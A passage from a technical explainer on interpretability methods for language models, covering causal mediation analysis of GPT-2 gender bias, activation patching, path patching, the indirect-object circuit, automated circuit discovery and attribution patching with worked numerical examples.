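| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
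| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The effects are tiny in an untrained copy of the model, so they must come from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The WinoBias results mostly support this, but the professions results show no steady trend with model size.

The Winobias and Winogender figures also depend on a filter. Vig and colleagues left out sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this kept 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The filter makes sense for studying how the model produces an effect when there is one, but the filtered averages overstate the typical effect.

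The paper's suggestion that women's professions carry stronger stereotypes is also doubtful. It rests on a reported average effect in GPT-2 XL of 255.22 for professions with a female stereotype and 89.31 for those with a male one. The female list has only 29 professions and the male list has well over 100, so the overall average should be close to the male figure. The reported overall average is 225.22, which fits only if the two labels are swapped.

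### Heads and neurons

A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger indirect effects than the rest. To find out how many heads account for the effect, Vig and colleagues built up a set one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the joint indirect effect most. Intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six added were in layers 4 and 5. In the untrained copy, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

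Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when Vig and colleagues added them, so ten heads can match the full set partly because some of the others cancel out.

The three heads with the largest effects seem to do different things. In an example from Vig and colleagues, one attends to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person. Heads also seem to work largely independently, since the sum of their separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. In the example network, by contrast, the separate effects of A, B and C add up to 3 and the joint effect is 6, a difference of 50%.

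For neurons, by contrast, the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but intervening on all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons strengthen one another's effects.

The choice of measure may explain much of this difference. The ratio p(he)/p(she) is the exponential of the difference between the two logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If each of 100 neurons raises the ratio by 5% when changed alone, their separate effects add up to 5. If their contributions to the logits are independent, changing all of them multiplies the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, for a joint effect of about 130. This is close to the pattern in GPT-2 small, even though the neurons in the example don't interact. Real neurons may well interact, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3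 is weak evidence that they do.

Only 4% of the neurons were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of those were in the word embedding or the first layer. This is less surprising than the result for heads, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

Vig and colleagues repeated several of these analyses with other measures, including plain differences between normalised probabilities, and the overall patterns held. They also tested two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and found that the effect was again concentrated in a few heads. Results were mixed for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words. Such models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and whether the effect was concentrated in BERT depended on the scoring method.

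### How direct and indirect effects can add up

The total effect for the heads was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the most important heads individually and for all heads together. This surprised Vig and colleagues, since GPT-2 is highly nonlinear and the effects need not add up.

However, a model doesn't need to be linear for this to happen. It is enough that the mediator's effect is the same whether the rest of the network is processing the original or the changed input:

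Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)).

In the example network, the left side is 6 − 2 = 4 and the right side is 1 − 0 = 1. The difference of 3 is the amount by which NDE + NIE falls short of the TE. If the output is instead y = A² + 2B³ and x goes from 0 to 2, the NIE for A is 4, the NDE is 16 and the TE is 20. This network is highly nonlinear, but the NDE and NIE still add up to the TE because no term contains both A and B.

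Vig and colleagues checked the condition by comparing its two sides for every head and every Winobias sentence. A linear fit had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0 and an R² of 0.78, so the two sides agree overall but not in every case. Most heads have almost no effect and satisfy the condition automatically, because both sides are close to zero. The result for all heads together is therefore more convincing, especially as the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except the smallest.

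The small size of the Winobias effects probably also helps explain why they are nearly additive. If two contributions each raise the ratio by 12% alone and are independent in the logits, together they raise it by 25.4%, barely more than the sum of 24%. Multiplying is nearly the same as adding for effects this small, but not when the total effect is above 100, as it is for the professions.

### Subject-verb agreement

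*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) applied the same method to grammar. After a singular subject, a model should give "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh", and making the subject plural should reverse this. Because the correct answer is clear, the task avoids the difficulty of separating bias from ordinary knowledge about gender.

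The study found that models used one of two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the syntactic structure of the sentence. Models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. Averaging over all kinds of sentences could therefore combine the two mechanisms and describe neither well. Larger models did not necessarily have stronger preferences for the correct form.

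Researchers are still studying whether different constructions share a mechanism. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units used for different types of agreement overlap. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model could use the same units for several types of agreement and still treat some sentence structures differently. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) returns to the question with activation patching, partly because some newer causal methods have to be trained and can overfit, and earlier studies of syntax that used them did too little to check whether their findings extend to unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

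### Mediators as a way to organise the field

Mueller and colleagues use mediation as a framework for all of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Their survey groups studies first by the kind of mediator, such as neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions that combine many neurons, and then by how researchers search for the important ones. Earlier surveys mostly grouped studies by technique. The kind of mediator limits the choice of search method. Researchers can test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one, but a layer has infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one requires some form of optimisation.

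Their definition of an indirect effect is broader than Pearl's because the mediator may take any alternative value, not only the one it would have on a changed input. Ablation therefore also measures an indirect effect. The sign convention is inconsistent. The survey's formula subtracts the intervened result from the normal one, while its diagram, like Vig and colleagues, subtracts the normal result from the intervened one.

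Mueller and colleagues expect more of an explanation than a large indirect effect. They look for mediators that are sparse (few components), general (valid for many inputs), selective (specific to the behaviour in question) and faithful to the original model. No single criterion is enough, since a researcher could achieve perfect faithfulness by treating the entire network as one mediator. The ten heads in GPT-2 small are sparse, and on the Winobias sentences they reproduce the joint effect of all 144 heads. Testing them for selectivity would require measuring what else changes in the model's output when their attention changes.

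## Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into a run on another input and measures how the output changes. The replacement values come from real inputs, as in causal mediation analysis. Researchers mostly use it to look for the components that matter for a particular task.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts. A language model completes the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The method takes three runs:

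1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored activation and let the later layers compute on from there.

If "Paris" is more likely in run 3 than in run 2, the component carries information that helps the model choose "Paris". Repeating run 3 for every component shows which ones carry such information.

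Researchers usually express the effect as a share of the whole difference between the two prompts. If m is the output measure, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", then

score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

A score of 0 means the patch did not change m, and a score of 1 means it restored m to its clean value. If m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A component that works against the correct answer has a negative score.

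### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. In the example network, let the clean input be x = 1, which gives y = 6, and the corrupted input be x = 0, which gives y = 0.

| Component patched | Points restored by denoising | Points removed by noising |
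|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The two columns give the sizes of the NIE and the NIE of the reverse change. They differ for A alone and B alone because of the 3AB term. Denoising A and noising B both leave the network with A on and B off, so the 1 point restored by denoising A and the 5 points lost by noising B add up to 6. Denoising therefore tests how much a component can restore while the others are still corrupted, and noising tests how much the network loses when that component is corrupted and the others are intact.

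### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in each direction can miss a component altogether. Suppose units P and Q are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a unit R combines them and determines the output.

| Gate | Denoising P alone | Noising P alone |
|---|---|---|
| R = P AND Q | R stays at 0 | R falls to 0 |
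| R = P OR Q | R rises to 1 | R stays at 1 |

Suppose components P and Q feed into a component R. Denoising patches an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. If R is an AND gate, denoising P or Q alone has no effect, because R needs both. If R is an OR gate, noising P or Q alone has no effect, because R needs only one of them. Patching R itself has an effect in both directions. In transformers, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when a backup head can take over. A score of 0 in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

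A positive score also does not show that a component produces the output on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, but of these four, only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron's clean activation was computed from clean inputs, so it already reflects the head's output.

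A change in the model's behaviour after noising a component shows that the component is part of the mechanism. Successful denoising shows that the patched components form a cross-section of the mechanism, meaning they carry everything the later layers need. A cross-section near the output can restore the behaviour completely and still reveal little about how the model computed the answer.

### Path patching

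Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes only one connection, so it can separate a component's direct effect from its effect through other components. The backup network from the discussion of ablation shows the difference:

A = x, D = max(0, x − A), y = A + D.

The clean input is x = 1, and the corrupted value of A is 0.

| What receives the corrupted value of A | D | y | Change in y |
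|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | – |
| D and the output (ordinary noising) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The output only | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D only | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Ordinary noising finds no effect because the two paths cancel. Path patching recovers A's direct contribution and also reveals the backup.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching for language models in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To test the path from one attention head to a later component, they first store the activations from an original and a changed sentence. They then rerun the original sentence with the sending head set to its value from the changed sentence and all other heads held at their original values, and record the receiving component's input. In a final run on the original sentence, they replace only that input with the recorded one and compute everything after it normally. Because the MLP layers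 between the sending head and the receiving component are recomputed, a "direct" effect here can pass through them but not through other attention heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching in GPT-2 small to find a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. The behaviour was ending a sentence with its indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right next word is "Mary", and the subject, "John", is wrong. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

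One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads that do this. They took the replacement activations from sentences of the same form with three different random names. Because no name repeats, these sentences have no clear answer.

Patching the path from each head to the logits identified three heads that strongly favoured the correct name. At the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them name movers, and tested whether they copy names in general by computing what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit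 of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so limit its loss when it is wrong.

The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". A head computes where to attend by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, and changing all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". In the normal run, these heads therefore steer attention away from the subject, so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads.

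They then tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid or where it stands. They copied the heads' activations from sentences in which one of these differed from the original, and measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John":

| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

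Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer "John", but exchanging the names alone does not. The heads carry both kinds of information, and position matters more. A head that only found "John" in the sentence would not necessarily produce this pattern, so the experiment tests a more specific claim than a single patching score can.

Tracing the S-inhibition heads' own inputs completed the circuit, which has 26 heads in seven classes:

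| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
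| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that dropout during training had encouraged the redundancy, but the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout.

The circuit covers only the attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of them made the model fail. The MLPs therefore do something the task requires that the circuit does not explain.

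### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. In these tests, M is the full model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit, averaging separately for each template over the sentences with three random names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name repeats.

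*Faithfulness* measures the gap between the model and the circuit as |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1. Leaving out heads that hurt performance can raise a circuit's score, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider an unsolved problem.

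*Completeness* asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same heads K are removed from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

A network that outputs max(A, B), with both units set to 1, shows how a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A circuit consisting of A alone is perfectly faithful, since both it and the network output 1. But if A is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1 because B is on, so the circuit is incomplete.

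*Minimality* requires each component in the circuit to be needed at least some of the time. For each component v, there should be a set K of other components such that, once K is removed, removing v makes a large difference. In the circuit of A and B, removing A makes no difference while B is present, but it does once B is removed. A third unit that never affects the output fails the test for every K.

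The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, too many to test every possible set K. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small completeness gaps, but a search that added heads one by one to maximize the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. Every head passed the minimality test, but some by as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

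Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With "John" in the inserted sentence, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the repeated "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

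### What the corrupted prompt changes

Activation patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several corrupted prompts. Changing the landmark to the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian shows where the model processes the language, but may miss the components that recall the fact. If both answers are places, patching will not find components that only represent that the answer should be a place.

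When Zhang and Nanda searched for the indirect-object circuit again, their results depended on which names they changed. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. Changing the first two names alters the content that the name movers copy, while changing the repeated name mainly alters which name they should copy.

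Prompts made by swapping words also need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built 45 sets of short Python programs with this property for all four models they tested. Within a set, one version has a comment or name that contradicts the code, for example "odd" in place of "even". They patched the residual stream in both directions and found the effect at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers.

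The choice of position can matter even more in models that take images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched activations in vision-language models between pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Patching the last token, the usual choice in language models, left 90 to 98% of the answers unchanged. Patching the whole sequence gave very different results, so the last-token result alone would have been misleading.

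### Gaussian noise or a matched token

When there is no suitable word to swap in, a researcher can instead add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words, as Meng and colleagues did when studying how models recall facts. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a matched word on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped words the peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

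The indirect-object task offers a possible explanation. On clean sentences, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but with noise the heads attended about equally to both names (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads' clean values, the normalised score reached 1.04 with swapped names but only 0.49 with noise.

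Noise therefore seems to disturb more than the information it was meant to remove. It also made one of the duplicate token heads appear to hurt performance, though Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping tokens gave the sharper peak. They still recommend swapping in a matched token wherever possible, because it produces the kind of prompt the model handles normally. Noise is also hard to calibrate. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise, the model can recover the correct answer without any patch.

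### Probability or logit difference

The effect of a logit change on a token's probability depends on the starting probability. If a component raises one token's logit by 2, that token's probability can go from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. A component that always makes the same contribution to the logits can therefore look trivial in one run and decisive in another.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. One negative name mover scored −0.022 and went undetected, although they did detect it using the logit difference. When they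 replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they found neither negative name mover.

The choice of measure can change where an effect appears to be. In the factual prompts with swapped words, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect was larger at the middle tokens when they measured logit difference.

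Both papers favour logit difference. It is unaffected by components that raise all names equally, and it changes roughly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream. However, it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely. A patch that only damages the corrupted run tends to have this effect, since the model starts out assigning the wrong answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately and comparing several measures.

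A yes-or-no measure, such as whether the top answer changes, can miss partial effects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses such a measure to study conflicts between an image and a model's learned knowledge, for example when the image shows a blue strawberry but the model has learned that strawberries are red. If three heads each supply a third of what is needed to change the answer, patching any one of them alone leaves the answer unchanged, so all three score 0.

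### Single layers or windows

Patching one layer at a time can produce effects too small to see, so some researchers patch a window of neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with adding up the layers' separate effects. With Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak effect from patching windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects.

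An interaction like the one between A and B in the example network can produce such a gap. In a transformer, patching neighbouring layers together may also stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. A high score for a window therefore measures the joint effect of its layers, and doesn't show that the central layer is important. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

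### Patching robot models

Recent work applies the method to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many of these models combine a vision-language model with a separate network, called the action expert, that computes the movements. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines which layers of the vision-language model the action expert relies on.

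The study patches the information passed to the action expert between runs in which the requested object is in different places. The output is a path through space, so the study generalises the normalised score. With τ for the path as a list of positions, the score is

E = (τ_patched − τ_original) · (τ_reference − τ_original) / |τ_reference − τ_original|².

The reference is the path the robot would take if asked for the other object in the same scene. E is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the reference and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. The action expert starts from random noise, so the study uses the same noise for both runs in each pair to keep it from affecting the comparison.

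In a model called MolmoBot, patching only the connection from layer 24 moved the path more than 50% of the way, and patching three connections centred on it moved the path close to 70% of the way. These measurements come only from the first moment of each episode, so the study also tested the finding by training models with fewer connections.

| Connections used by MolmoBot | Average success |
|---|---|
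| All 36 (released model) | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25, trained from scratch | 46.7% |
| Layer 24, adapted from the released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12, adapted from the released model | 17.8% |

The last two models had the same amount of additional training, so the large gap between them supports the patching result. But layer 12 is only one control, and another late layer might have done nearly as well as layer 24.

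The choice of corrupted instruction matters in these models too. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, corrupted instructions in five ways. In the model GR00T N1.7, reversing directions such as "left" and "right" had the largest effect in early layers. Naming an object not in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. These results come from a gradient approximation, which matched real patching closely in that model (r = 0.946) but not in another model, π0.5 (r = 0.089).

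A basic control is to patch a run with its own activation. The output should not change, so any effect comes from an error in the code or a side effect of the procedure. Ding and Zhang (2026) used this control in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a study of a language model's answers to questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced its state at the last token in layer 27 with the state from a matched question that agreed with common sense. Accuracy rose from 0 to 57.1%, well above the results for a random state and for the model's own state, so the effect is specific to the matched questions. But the model has only 28 layers, so the patch may have carried over an answer that was already nearly complete.

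The same issue affects a result from Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into another at every time step. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, which they take as evidence that the model replays movements to fixed coordinates. But they replaced the action expert's state in layers 16 and 17 at every position used to compute the movement. π0.5 has 18 layers, so if the numbering starts at 0, these are the last two. Copying their state is nearly the same as copying the movement, so the robot would follow the recorded path however the model had computed it.

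Grant and colleagues ran controls that rule out some other explanations. Copying activations from another episode of the same task barely changed the success rate on three of four sets of tasks, for example from 93.2% to 91.0%. On the fourth, which has longer tasks, the success rate fell from 86.0% to 75.2%, so the procedure itself did some harm there. On a physical robot arm, copied activations made the arm switch to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. The arm never switched without an intervention or when they pushed the activations in a random direction.

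## Finding the responsible components without testing every set

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between its parts. Testing each connection on 1,000 prompts would take over 32 million runs, and larger models have more connections and take longer to run.

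The number of sets is a much bigger problem, since N components have 2ᴺ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads alone. Because of backups and interactions, a researcher can't work out a set's effect from its members' individual effects. Practical methods either search a tiny fraction of the sets or estimate effects without running the model again for each one.

### Choosing components one at a time

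The search that takes the least compute ranks components by their separate effects and keeps the top k. It works when effects add up, but it misses components that duplicate each other. For example, if y = max(A, B) and both units are on, noising either one alone leaves y unchanged, so both score 0.

Greedy search measures the effects again after every choice. Choosing ten heads this way, as Vig and colleagues did, takes 144 tests for the first head, 143 for the second and so on, or 1,395 in total, compared with about 8 × 10¹⁴ tests to try every set of ten. Greedy search can still get stuck at the first step. When P and Q feed an AND gate, denoising either one alone restores nothing, so neither ranks above an irrelevant component.

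### Pruning connections with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the whole network and remove connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, much as Wang and colleagues did by hand:

1. Start at the output, with every connection in the circuit.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with the activation from the corrupted prompt.
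3. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions are now from the full model's. If the distance grew by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing all connections into this component, move to the next one back.

The distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

For y = max(A, B), we can measure distance by the change in y and set τ to 0.5. If ACDC tests A first, y stays at 1, so ACDC removes A's connection. Removing B's as well would lower y to 0, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds a working circuit where ranking by separate effects found nothing. However, the circuit is incomplete, and testing B first would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

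The tests of ACDC used circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In one, GPT-2 small continues sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which the manual work had also found. On two tiny transformers, each built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. So automating the search doesn't remove the need to choose a good replacement value. ACDC also needs up to one run per connection, so it mainly saves the researcher's time.

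### Learned masks

Gradient descent can adjust all the components together. Conmy and colleagues adapted a method called subnetwork probing, which gives each component i a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 and sets its activation to

mᵢ · (clean activation) + (1 − mᵢ) · (corrupted activation).

Training adjusts the mask values mᵢ while the network's weights stay fixed. The training objective favors predictions close to the full model's and penalizes every component kept. Training ends by rounding each mᵢ to 0 or 1. The α values in GAN dissection are a similar kind of mask.

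Since all the mᵢ change together, a mask can find P and Q where greedy search gets stuck. But it doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. With y = max(A, B), keeping both units doubles the penalty without improving anything, so the best mask drops one. Masks can also take a lot of memory. *MIB* tested uniform gradient sampling, a mask method by Li and Janson, but could run it only on its two smallest models.

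### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. If a component's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on the other, and M is the output measure, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each number in a. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the network, so estimating every effect takes only one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this method to connections by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

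In the example network, y = A + 2B + 3AB, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 + 3B = 4 for A and 2 + 3A = 5 for B. Noising lowers each activation by 1, so the estimates are −4 and −5. Both are exact, because y is linear in A when B is fixed and linear in B when A is fixed.

The estimate for a single unit fails when the output curves. Suppose that

y = 1 − e⁻ᵃ,

which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. If a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising lowers y by 0.95. The gradient at a = 3 is only 0.05, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.15. A researcher would probably dismiss this unit, although it accounts for almost the whole output.

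KL divergence causes a more extreme failure. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the divergence between the model and itself is 0, its minimum, so all gradients there are zero. Every component then scores 0, so EAP needs a different measure, such as logit difference.

### Averaging gradients along the way

Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from the saliency method of integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

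score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(blend k).

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sending component's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input. Five steps were enough in practice. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero on the blended prompts.

They compared the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using a faithfulness score where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task, leading by about 0.1 on the task with years and by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP gave too little weight to the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the indirect-object task, however, both methods levelled off at 0.6 with logit difference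 as the measure, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects than EAP's did, and it was better at picking out the few most important connections. However, its errors in estimating those effects were not consistently smaller.

The example network suggests another possible reason. As x goes from 1 to 0, A and B fall together, so A's gradient, 1 + 3B, averages 2.5 and B's averages 3.5. The exact effect of noising one unit is higher, at 4 for A and 5 for B, but the two averages add up to 6, the joint effect, because they divide the interaction between A and B, which the separate effects count twice. A circuit test corrupts thousands of connections together, so scores that account for joint corruption could select better circuits even if they estimate the effects of single patches less accurately.

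### Second-order corrections

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, try to make the estimates of single patches more accurate by addressing two causes of missed components. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero, so they recompute the attention exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. When positive and negative effects nearly cancel, a small error can hide the component, so they repeat the backward pass, each time removing the gradient through one layer.

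Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a more general correction. With δ = a′ − a, the error of the linear estimate is

½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H contains the second derivatives of M and describes how the gradient itself changes. For a single number, the first term is ½M″(a)δ². One more backward pass computes it for a component, without having to build the whole of H. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K steps and apply the corrected estimate at each.

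The curve y = 1 − e⁻ᵃ shows how the methods compare:

| Estimate of the change in y | a from 3 to 0 | a from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Linear | −0.15 | 3.00 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.69 | 1.26 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.37 | −1.50 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.90 | 0.88 |

Starting from 0, the one-step correction overshoots so far that it gets the sign wrong. Five steps fix this but require about ten backward passes.

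Zhang and Wang found that a component's own curvature, such as how sharply a neuron's activation function bends, can't stand in for the curvature of the whole network, although it would take less compute to measure. Across three families of models, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch. In the one-variable case, a could come from a unit that simply copies its input and has no curvature of its own.

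They measured accuracy on the five components with the largest true effects, as the average error divided by the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Linear | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
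| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task, apart from the overshoot in Pythia-410M, but hardly helps with factual recall. On factual prompts in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, five second-order steps and ten averaged gradients left almost the same error, 40.7% and 40.6%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, so either they need far more steps or something other than smooth curvature is causing the error. The paper also reports that one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72 to 90%. This seems inconsistent with its comparison of 14 model-task combinations, where only one reduction exceeds 62%.

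The curvature term also gives a reliability score,

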